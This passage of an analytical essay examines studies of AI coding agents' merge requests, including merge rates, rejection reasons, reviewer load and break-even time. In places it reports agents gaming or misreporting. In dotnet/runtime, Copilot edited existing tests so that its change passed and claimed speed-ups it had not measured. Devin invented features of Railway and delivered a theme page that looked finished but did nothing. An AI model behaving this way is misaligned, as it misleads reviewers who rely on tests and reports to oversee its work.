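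If a developer deletes that line or renames the branch, the search misses the merge request, which may end up in the comparison group of human work. Li and colleagues also note that people use Cursor and Claude Code mainly on their own computers, so GitHub shows only part of what these agents do.

The version of the dataset described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 merge requests from 116,211 repositories, collected up to August 1, 2025. Many studies use a subset of 33,596 merge requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), the agents' requests in this subset date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they show what agents did with the models of that time.

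The subset contains 4,923 links between merge requests and issues, so at most 15% of the requests have an issue attached. For the others, the task was presumably described in a prompt or chat message that AIDev doesn't include, so researchers can't compare the patch with what somebody asked for.

### How many requests the projects merged

Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, found that projects had merged 24,014 of the 33,596 agent merge requests they studied, or 71.5%. They counted requests that were still open as not merged, while Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, excluded open requests.

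| Agent | Merge requests | Merged, open requests counted | Merged, open requests left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 55.0% |

About a fifth of Copilot's requests were still open. Without them, its merge rate is almost the same as Devin's.

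Codex submitted 65% of the merge requests, so the overall merge rate mostly reflects its results. Projects merged only 51% of the other four agents' requests, where the total includes requests that were still open.

Excluding open requests, projects merged 82.6% of people's requests, slightly below the rate for Codex. But the human requests came from repositories with at least 500 stars, which seem to be stricter. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* counts 3,989 closed Codex requests in repositories of that size, of which 71% were merged. Subtracting these from the totals in the table gives Codex a merge rate of about 89% in repositories with fewer stars over the same months. That figure is approximate because the count for the larger repositories leaves out requests that only bots had reviewed, but the gap is still large.

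The ranking of the agents also depends on the sample. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 489 Python repositories up to November 2025. Those repositories merged 69% of Copilot's closed requests and 38% of Devin's, although the two agents had about the same merge rate in AIDev. A record from a single project, such as Copilot's in dotnet/runtime, at least avoids mixing projects with different standards.

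### Whether the type of task explains the differences

Ehsani and colleagues report merge rates of 84% for documentation, 79% for CI changes, 74% for build changes, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance work. Agents therefore seem to be better at writing documentation than at fixing bugs.

The figure for bug fixes is misleading, though. Across all five agents, projects merged about 71% of new features, more than the 64% for bug fixes. But most individual agents did at least as well on fixes as on features:

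| Agent | Features merged | Bug fixes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 81% | 82% |
| Cursor | 60% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 57% | 57% |
| Devin | 54% | 43% |
| Copilot | 38% | 42% |

The combined merge rate for fixes is low largely because Copilot and Devin, the agents with the lowest merge rates, submitted 40% of the fixes but only 25% of the features. Documentation had a higher merge rate than features for every agent, so that advantage seems real. It may have little to do with the agents' ability, since a mistake in a README rarely breaks anything and reviewers can accept documentation changes with less worry.

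Copilot did more bug fixing than Codex, but this doesn't explain its lower merge rate. If Copilot had worked on Codex's mix of tasks and kept its own merge rate for each type, its overall rate would still have been about 43%. Harder tasks could still account for part of the gap, because tasks of the same type, such as bug fixes, can differ greatly in difficulty.

### Who starts the agent, and who sees its failures

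People also start the agents in different ways, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Maintainers assign issues to Copilot, and people use Devin through the chat service Slack or a web page. Developers start Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly from an editor, a terminal or another program.

A developer who works with an agent directly can correct it along the way and throw away a bad result before anyone else sees it. In this period, Copilot opened a merge request whenever someone used it, so its failures were public.

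A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let $s$ be the share of an agent's attempts that the project would merge, and $d$ the share of the remaining attempts that the developer discards in private. If the developer never discards a good attempt, the public merge rate is

$$m = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)(1-d)}$$

Suppose 43% of an agent's attempts are good enough to merge ($s = 0.43$). If developers discard none of the bad attempts, the merge rate $m$ is also 43%, the same as Copilot's. If they privately discard 84% of the bad attempts ($d = 0.84$), $m$ rises to about 83%, the same as Codex's. AIDev has no data on discarded attempts, so the real value of $d$ is unknown, and Codex may simply have written better patches.

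The speed of the decisions suggests that many Codex users had made up their minds beforehand. In repositories with more than 500 stars, Li and colleagues found that the median time to merge was 18 minutes for Codex's requests, 3.9 hours for people's and 17.2 hours for Copilot's. Eighteen minutes is enough to review a small patch, but merges would also be this fast if the developer who had asked for the change often merged it.

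Individual users can affect the averages too. One developer in the dataset submitted 164 requests with an agent in three days, after submitting 176 without one over three years. If an agent has only a few hundred requests, a handful of such people could account for much of its merge rate.

### The recorded reasons for rejection

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected requests to find the main reason for each rejection. Thirty-eight were no longer on GitHub, so they read the remaining 562.

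| Main reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed CI | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect implementation | 19 |
| Incomplete implementation | 15 |
| Only set-up or test content | 13 |
| Agent didn't follow reviewers' instructions | 9 |
| Description showed a misunderstanding of the task | 7 |
| Licence problem | 4 |
| Wrong branch | 2 |

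The agent may have missed what was asked for in five of these categories: unwanted features, incorrect implementations, incomplete implementations, ignored instructions and misunderstood tasks. These account for 74 of the 562 requests (13%), or 22% of the 334 that remain after excluding the 228 that nobody properly reviewed.

Some of the 74 probably don't belong in that category. The examples of unwanted features include one request that newer work had replaced and another that a maintainer found too big to review, and neither comment says that the agent misunderstood anything.

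The count probably leaves out other cases. A patch that fails CI may have changed behaviour that the issue implied should stay the same. If all 99 CI failures were cases of missed intent, the share would rise to 173 of 334, or 52%, but many may have been formatting errors or missing dependencies. The 228 unreviewed requests could also include any number of misread tasks. The 13% covers only rejections where somebody noticed and recorded such a problem, so the true share could be much higher.

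The duplicate merge requests are weak evidence about the agents' code. One maintainer closed a request because another request had combined several related changes. Some developers may also have run an agent several times on the same task and kept the version they liked best.

### Rejections without an explanation

Nakashima and colleagues read 654 rejected requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people, and found no explicit feedback in 67.9% of them. The share was 69.0% for agents' requests and 62.4% for people's, so projects often reject requests without explicit feedback, whether an agent or a person wrote them.

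More than 80% of the rejections for Codex, Copilot and Cursor came without an explanation, compared with about half for Devin and Claude Code. Another 32% of Devin's rejections were due to inactivity, because Devin can close its own requests when nobody responds. It closed one with the comment that nothing had happened for more than seven days, which could also be the case if a maintainer were on holiday.

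Some merge requests were experiments that users never meant to merge. One user wrote, "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this." Such experiments made up 2.9% of the agents' rejected merge requests.

Reviewers gave poor design as the reason for 5.5% of the rejections of people's merge requests (six requests) and 0.9% of the rejections of agents' (five requests). With so few cases, the difference is weak evidence that the agents designed better software. Reviewers may be less willing to explain a design problem when the contributor is a program.

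*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* draws on CI results and the circumstances of each closure as well as the comments, and excludes requests that only bots had reviewed. Of 353 rejections, 126 (35.7%) were clear agent failures, meaning that checks or tests failed or a reviewer said the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) had workflow causes, such as duplicates, inactivity or requests opened as tests. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason.

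The study concludes that rejections "substantially overstate agent error", which is true if one assumes that every rejection is the agent's fault. But agent failures accounted for 53% of the 236 rejections with a visible reason. Farrag also cites a study in which a language model classified rejected requests that had review comments. It found functional failures to be the main problem.

The study's combined counts show that the merge rate is a poor indicator of clear agent failures. The last column of this table multiplies each agent's rejection rate by the share of its sampled rejections that were clear agent failures.

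| Agent | Closed requests rejected | Sampled rejections that were agent failures | Estimated clear failures among all closed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 29% | 15 of 22 | 19% |
| Codex | 29% | 54 of 113 | 14% |
| Copilot | 41% | 19 of 57 | 14% |
| Devin | 46% | 37 of 153 | 11% |

Projects rejected Devin's merge requests most often, yet Devin had the lowest rate of clear failures. These failure rates are rough estimates, and Cursor's is based on only 22 rejections. Some of the unexplained rejections may also have been failures. If they were failures as often as the explained ones, the failure rates would be about 21% for Codex, 22% for Copilot and 16% for Devin. The agents' order by failure rate would still not match their order by merge rate.

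### What a merge tells us

A merge is also limited evidence that a patch did what the issue asked. In the more popular repositories, Li and colleagues found no explicit review for 58% of agents' merge requests and 75% of people's. Somebody may have read the patch without leaving a comment, but the record doesn't show how carefully they read it or whether they compared it with the issue.

The study of 717 decisions also examined 364 merged requests. In 288 of them (79%), there was no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or added commits. The agent revised its work after feedback in 28, and a reviewer added commits in another 28. These changes mostly added missing tests, corrected the CI configuration or made the patch follow the project's conventions.

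Copilot and Devin accounted for 54 of the 56 merges with visible help. Only 1 of the 167 merged Codex requests had any. Codex's patches may have needed less work, or its users may have done that work before opening the request. The projects may also have had lower standards. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests, so merging with little or no review could easily let some of the same faults through.

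### The Claude Code field study

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 merge requests made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with an equal number that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without it. Excluding requests that were still open, the projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code requests and 91.0% of the others.

This design removes much of the difference among users and among projects. It also explains why the merge rate is higher than the 71.3% for Claude Code in AIDev. The study included repositories with as few as 10 stars and excluded 176 requests because not enough human work by the same developer could be found. The remaining developers were mostly established contributors, who probably knew what their projects' maintainers wanted.

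They also supplied much of that knowledge to the agent. Claude Code runs in the developer's terminal, where the developer can give it instructions, review the changes and ask for corrections before submitting anything. The 83.8% is therefore the success rate of a developer working with an agent. It doesn't show how often Claude Code would have succeeded with only an issue like Ana's.

Watanabe and colleagues counted commits after the first one as revisions, and 214 of the 475 merged requests (45.1%) had them. The share was 41.5% for the developers' other work, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. When a Claude Code request had revisions, they typically changed almost as many lines as the first commit.

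Commit counts measure repair only roughly. They miss corrections a developer makes before the first commit, and they treat work planned as three commits as if it had been revised twice. Humans also didn't make all the revisions themselves, since Claude was a co-author in 88 of the 214 requests.

The researchers also sorted the revisions by purpose, and a request could have several:

| Purpose | Share of revised requests |
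|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 45.1% |
| Updating documentation | 27.4% |
| Restructuring code | 25.7% |
| Correcting style | 22.1% |
| Adding or changing tests | 15.5% |
| Adding features | 14.6% |

(The paper gives 214 revised requests in one place and bases these percentages on 226 in another. It is a coincidence that 45.1% is also the share of merged requests with revisions.)

The bug fixes affected 102 requests, about a fifth of those merged. In one, the agent's code only printed a warning when a file operation failed, and the revision made the program stop instead of continuing with data that might be damaged. Any developer would probably recognise that mistake. The added features are harder to interpret. In one request, the agent had written a basic way to comment on code through GitHub's interface for AI tools, and a later commit extended it to comments on several lines. This may have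 been an unstated requirement, or an idea that came up after the agent had finished.

### Fixes after the merge

A fault that gets past review may lead to a later merge request to fix it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for such fixes in the AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. They searched for merges within the next 30 days that were labelled as bug fixes and changed at least one file from the original change. Then they used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether each candidate repaired the original change. In a manual check, 90% of the fixes it had accepted were genuine.

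Of 4,505 merged agent requests with the full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix and 4.5% had a verified one. Half of the fixes came within the first week. Over a shared period, the rate of verified fixes was 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

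Some of this difference could come from how the study found fixes. It searched the agents' and people's requests in AIDev, which includes only a sample of the requests people submitted, so it would often have missed fixes written by people. People made 89% of the fixes found for human work but only 27% of those found for agents' work, so the study probably missed more of the fixes to human work. The same problem makes it hard to trust the finding that agents wrote most of the fixes to their own changes.

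Working habits could also affect the number of follow-up fixes. A developer with a fast agent may merge a first attempt and fix it in a second request, while another developer would fix it before merging. The first developer would then have more follow-up fixes even if the final code was just as good.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent requests with 2,275 merged human ones from Python repositories and found that the agents' requests contained commits that introduced bugs at similar or lower rates. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite work by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers changed agents' code less often than people's, but that the changes to agents' code were more often corrections.

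So it is still unclear whether agents' merged work has more defects than people's. All of these studies also count only defects that somebody noticed. If the web shop had merged its agent's patch, a 30-day search would have missed the defect unless, within those 30 days, a customer got into the wrong account and reported it, and a developer traced the problem to the shortened addresses.

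## How much human work early deployments needed

Giving an issue to an agent saves the time it takes to write the patch, but people still have five kinds of work to do. They specify the task, which includes recording the project's conventions and setting up an environment where the agent can build the software. They supervise the run, at least enough to stop it when it gets stuck. They review the patch and repair it. They are also responsible for the result. If a faulty patch logs a web shop's customer into a stranger's account, the customer will complain to the shop.

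### When delegation saves time

Let $T$ be the time a person would need to do the task alone, and $u$ the share of the agent's patches that turn out to be usable. When a patch isn't usable, the person does the task after all. Delegating therefore takes, on average,

$$t_{\text{spec}} + t_{\text{review}} + (1-u)T$$

where the first two terms are the time spent specifying and reviewing. This is less than $T$ only if

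$$t_{\text{spec}} + t_{\text{review}} < uT$$

If 15% of an agent's merge requests are usable, people can spend up to 13.5 minutes specifying and reviewing each attempt at a 90-minute task before the agent stops saving them time. If 68% are usable, the limit is about 61 minutes. The two deployments described below had these success rates.

The rule omits the time spent on repairs and wrong merges. If half of the usable patches at the 68% rate each need a 26-minute repair, the allowance drops from 61 minutes to 52. The 26 minutes is METR's rough estimate for patches that had passed the tests. If 3% of all attempts also end in a wrong merge that creates ten hours of extra work, the allowance drops to 34 minutes.

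One-off preparation also takes human time. Forty hours spent on instructions and build scripts adds less than three minutes per merge request when spread over 878 requests, but two hours when spread over 20. A team's first few requests will therefore rarely save time, however good the model is.

### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Husain, Flath and Whitaker gave Cognition's agent 20 tasks at the research lab Answer.AI (*Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, 2025). Three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive.

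Three of the 20 tasks succeeded, a rate of 15%, though with so few tasks the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. One of the three successes was a set of research notes with sample code that wasn't entirely correct. All the tasks that involved changing an existing project failed, and most tracker issues ask for that kind of change.

The team's first success with Devin gave it reason to be hopeful. Devin copied data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, and needed only a few minutes of a person's attention. If delegating a 90-minute task requires five minutes of attention, it saves time on average at any success rate above 6%.

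The failures took much more attention. One team member asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway. Railway doesn't support this, but Devin spent more than a day on it and invented features that Railway doesn't have. The team classed the result as inconclusive because the request was faulty. Someone who checked Railway's documentation after an hour could have ended the run, but delegating the task was supposed to make such checks unnecessary.

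Another task was to check user input for conflicts with values in a database. A team member spent several hours working through Devin's attempts, gave up, and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes. Under the break-even rule, this person should have stopped after 13.5 minutes. Stopping that early is hard when a patch looks almost right. Flath recalls thinking he only needed to tweak a few things, then changing more and more until starting from scratch would have been faster.

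A result could also look finished when it wasn't. Devin built a sample page for a colour theme, and the page looked good, but someone who tried to modify the theme found that it did nothing. The colours came from the default settings.

Husain and colleagues could not predict which tasks Devin would succeed at, so they could not raise the success rate by choosing better ones. Whitaker thought Devin could handle only tasks so small that he could do them faster himself. This fits the rule, because $uT$ shrinks as the task gets smaller, while writing a request and reading a patch always take a few minutes. The team went back to tools such as Cursor, where a developer directs each step. This takes more supervision, but the developer notices a mistake before the agent builds on it.

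### Ten months of Copilot in dotnet/runtime

Stephen Toub of Microsoft analysed a much larger record, the use of GitHub's Copilot coding agent in dotnet/runtime from May 19, 2025 to March 22, 2026. This repository holds the core of Microsoft's .NET platform and has about 14 million lines of text and code. Maintainers had the agent open 878 merge requests. They merged 535 and closed 253, and the other 90 were still open.

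Excluding requests that were still open, the agent's merge rate was 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's staff and 79.7% for outside contributors. The gap would probably be wider on equal tasks, because maintainers tended to give the agent small, well-defined tasks and keep the ones that needed judgment.

| Type of task | Requests | Merged, open requests left out |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and clean-up | 77 | 84.7% |
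| Tests | 99 | 75.6% |
| Restructuring code | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |
| Other | 26 | 11.5% |

The agent did best when the request already determined the result, as with deleting code that no longer runs. For performance work, it could write a complicated optimisation if someone told it exactly what to do, but it claimed speed-ups it had not measured. The team now requires benchmark results before merging any performance change.

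Toub found that vague bug reports led to patches that might fix a symptom but miss the cause. Even a clear report could be too narrow. In one case, a developer reported that a decoder for Base64, a way of writing data as text, wrongly rejected some small output buffers when the input contained spaces. The agent fixed that case correctly, but the developer later noticed other variations of the same bug and had to reopen the issue.

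The break-even rule doesn't suit every request in this record. Of the 464 requests linked to an issue, 20% concerned issues more than two years old. Nobody was about to spend $T$ on those issues, so the agent saved no one any time. For these requests, it is more useful to compare the value of the fix with the time people spent getting it.

### How much of the improvement came from setup

The merge rate rose from 41.7% in May 2025 to about 71% in the first months of 2026. Toub explains the increase by arguing that "preparation matters more than the model".

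In the first few weeks, the agent could not compile its own code or run a test. The repository had no instruction file at launch, and the agent's firewall blocked packages that the build needed. On one request, about reading the Unicode version on iOS, the agent struggled with the build while people posted more than a hundred comments, many from hostile onlookers. The team then opened the firewall, added setup steps, and wrote build instructions for the repository.

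Microsoft gives merge rates of 38.1% before the first of these changes and 69% after them. The first figure must mean 8 of 21 requests, given that there were only 24 in the whole month. The second covers everything up to March 2026, including the work of much newer models. Grouping the monthly figures separates the two periods:

| Period | Requests merged or closed | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 24 | 42% |
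| June to October 2025 | 172 | 62% |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | 592 | 71% |

The jump from 38% to 62% was too quick for better models to explain much of it and too large to be chance, even with 21 requests. Setup is probably the main cause, although maintainers were also learning what to ask for.

Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear benefit from instruction files in controlled tests. That result is compatible with the gain in dotnet/runtime if most of the gain came from letting the agent build and test its code, which the agents in the controlled tests could already do. The written conventions may still have saved reviewers some work. For instance, the team tells the agent in its file not to test the exact wording of error messages, because the wording changes with the user's language.

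The later rise of nine points has no clear cause. Newer models arrived, and users could now choose among them. The team kept adding to its instructions and built tools for jobs such as benchmarking. Maintainers also had more experience in choosing tasks.

A shift between the types of task in the table can't explain much. If every feature and performance request had been a bug fix and had merged at the bug-fix rate, the overall merge rate would have risen by only 1.5 points. Choosing clearer bugs could have mattered more, but the record has no measure of clarity. Individual practice with the tool seems to matter little, since the ten heaviest users had a merge rate of 69.2%, compared with 66.1% for the other 60.

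The age of the code doesn't reliably explain differences between projects either. Microsoft contrasts dotnet/runtime with a software kit it began in 2025, which had a merge rate of 77.3%. But Aspire, which dates from 2023, had the lowest rate of the seven repositories compared (64.8%), while the decades-old C# compiler project had a rate of 74.7%.

### Comments and commits on the agent's work

The 67.9% merge rate includes patches that needed more work after they were delivered. Toub divided the commits on merged requests into those made before the first human comment and those made after it. Of the 529 merged requests with a complete history, 158 had no commits after that comment, which is about 20% of all requests that the maintainers decided on. With $u$ at 20%, the allowance for a 90-minute task is 18 minutes. The 61-minute figure applies only if the repairs take no time.

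People did a good part of the repair, writing 838 of the 2,170 commits that followed the first human comment. The agent wrote the rest. At least one person had committed to 52.3% of the agent's merged requests, while someone other than the author had committed to 10.3% of the merged requests written by people. Some of these commits may only have brought a branch up to date, but the fivefold difference is hard to explain that way.

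The maintainers merged 86.2% of the agent's merge requests that had human commits and 55.1% of those that had none. People fix patches they already want and leave failed experiments alone, so the 31-point gap does not show how much a human commit raises the chance of a merge.

The agent's merged requests had a median of 10 comments and an average of 16.5, compared with 7 and 12.4 for people's. These figures include the agent's own replies and messages from bots. Human comments alone come to about 9.5 per merged agent request.

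Microsoft used Claude Opus 4.6 to sort those human comments. The model classed 45.3% as specific suggestions about the code and only 1.8% as questions about the approach or design. Toub infers that the agent generally understood what an issue required when it completed a task successfully. This inference is limited to successful tasks, and a patch based on a serious misreading is unlikely to be among the merged ones.

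The 253 closed requests are less reassuring. The same model attributed 41 closures to a wrong approach, 32 to replacement by a better request, and 20 to a rejected design. The largest group, 112 requests, consisted mostly of drafts that expired after 30 days without a review. Toub blames these on the team's handling of its backlog, not on the agent. But nobody examined the patches, so the number that missed the intent is unknown.

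Supervising an agent sometimes meant repeating a request. One maintainer asked for tests that covered as close to 100% of a cryptography library as possible, and the agent stopped at 71.8%. After four more prompts, including one that set a target of 90%, coverage had reached 75.1%.

Other supervision required knowledge of the project. One issue proposed that .NET should reject certain odd search patterns, such as `^*`. The agent made the change neatly and edited the existing tests so that they passed, so a reviewer who looked only at the test results would have merged it. Toub read the edits and realised that the original tests recorded a deliberate decision to accept such patterns, so he closed both the merge request and the issue. He estimates that finding this out himself would have taken several hours, so the patch still saved time even though it was unusable.

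### The load on reviewers

In January 2026, Toub started nine merge requests from his phone during a flight. He estimates that a careful review of changes this complex takes 30 to 60 minutes each, so he created between five and nine hours of work for his colleagues. A week later, three were still open, partly because reviewers had not reached them. Seven of the nine eventually merged.

If specifying one of these changes takes five minutes and reviewing it takes 30 to 60, the total is 35 to 65 minutes. For a 90-minute task at a usable share of 68%, the result ranges from a clear saving to a small loss. The rule also treats everyone's minutes as interchangeable. The person on the plane saves time while the reviewers lose it, and in dotnet/runtime two people wrote 36% of all human feedback on the agent's requests.

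He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem across a whole company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 merge requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers mostly used Cursor and Claude Code, which they direct themselves, so the results describe AI-assisted work more than work on issues handed to an agent.

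The company reached its target in the tenth month, when about 90% of its requests were labeled as AI-authored. The number of requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of merge requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
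| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of merge requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many requests, so the number with a comment still rose by roughly two thirds. The typical reviewer commented on about as many requests per month as before and approved about twice as many as before without writing anything.

After adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that AI-authored requests also took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other requests by the same developer in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments, but no more rounds of revision. The AI-authored requests may have involved harder work, so the extra time may not be due to AI. Across the company, delays shrank again in 2026 because more requests bypassed detailed human review. The slowest tenth of requests that still got detailed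 review took at least 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the rise.

Experience may reduce some of this work. Three months after developers started using AI, their output was about 1.5 times its original level, and after nine months it was twice the original level. Models improved over the same months, and the study could not separate that effect from the effect of experience. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance.

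These results don't test the break-even rule directly, because the study counts merge requests, not the hours people spent on them. He et al. cite a trial that did measure time, in which Becker et al. found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025.

Human decisions can limit output even when nobody has to ask for each patch. In *The Impact of Automated Repository Maintenance Assistance*, Syme summarises a trial by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, in which an agent proposed work unprompted in 13 open-source repositories. The projects closed 578 issues, and the median project closed them eight times as fast as before. Many of the projects had been largely dormant, so a small absolute increase could produce a large multiple. Syme names the rate at which maintainers decided to act as the most important factor.

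### Merge requests that only one person saw

The thorough reviews in dotnet/runtime are not typical of public repositories. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a study by Raida and Hou of 25,264 merge requests by agents from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer reviewed the agent's code, made any fixes and decided whether to merge it. The merge rate was almost the same with one developer (81.2%) as with several people (80.3%).

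The median repository in that study had only one or two agent requests in three months. At that rate, forty hours of preparation would take years to save as much time as it used. Many projects therefore probably never prepare, so their agents remain early versions in the second sense.

Whether one person is enough depends partly on whether the agent counts as the author or as a tool. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 50.2% of agents' merge requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. When an agent's request did receive comments, they most often came only from the person who had started the agent. That person is a reviewer if the agent is the author, but if the agent is a tool, they are checking their own work, and independent review has declined sharply.

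The second view seems more accurate for missed intent. The person who wrote the prompt will notice if a patch departs from it, but may not realize that they misread the issue when writing it.

Human review of agents' work was also less common in other studies. In the group that *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) calls unprivileged, outside reviewers looked at 63.6% of agents' requests and 82.7% of people's. The odds of a human review were 64% lower for agents after adjustment for size, tests and the project's popularity. Farrag cites work by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened in a smaller share of agents' requests than of people's, the opposite of Microsoft's experience.

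When reviewers look at AI-written code, they seem to spend more effort on it than on human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. A project's average review load can therefore be low either because its agents write good patches or because nobody reviews them.

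### Answering for merged code

After a merge, somebody has to notice any faults and get them fixed. The available data on reverts show no obvious disaster. In dotnet/runtime, the team reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged requests (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). In the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of reverts fell slightly. Reverts are a coarse measure, though, because a team tends to revert a change that breaks the build, while a mistake like the shop's may stay in the code for months.

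Agents can also write the later fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that Copilot opened 95% of the fixes to its own merged requests, while people opened 38% of the fixes to Codex's. The search probably missed many fixes by people. Even when an agent writes a fix, a person normally has to notice the fault, ask for the repair and approve it.

Developers can be legally responsible for code that doesn't feel like their own. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Treude which found that agents' terms of service consistently make the user responsible for the generated code. They also cite work by Seo and colleagues, in which developers felt less ownership of code as the agent became more autonomous.

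### Human work with the models of late 2026

No public record as detailed as Microsoft's seems to exist for models released since March 2026. The closest figure to a current intervention rate comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about how the company's own researchers use agents. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

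It isn't clear what those hours measure. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes them as the time a person would need, while Fortune (2026) describes them as the time the agents took. An agent may finish a day of human work in an hour, so the two readings imply tasks of very different sizes. The figure also excludes failed tasks, and an intervention could be a one-line answer or an afternoon of debugging.

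If the hours measure how long a person would take, an agent that needs some help can still save a lot of time. For a six-hour task and a usable share of 50%, the break-even rule gives a limit of three hours for specifying and reviewing. Two ten-minute interventions would take only 20 minutes of that, but reviewing six hours' worth of code could take most of it.

Surveys suggest that many teams now lack time for review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a November survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored the survey and so had an interest in this result.

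CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that product managers used to sort through requests before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now that anyone can turn an idea into code, he said, "review is the only gate left". If he is right, teams have moved work from specifying changes to reviewing them, when a misunderstanding takes more effort to correct.

In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 14% reported clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and 26% were very confident that they understood it as well as code written by people.
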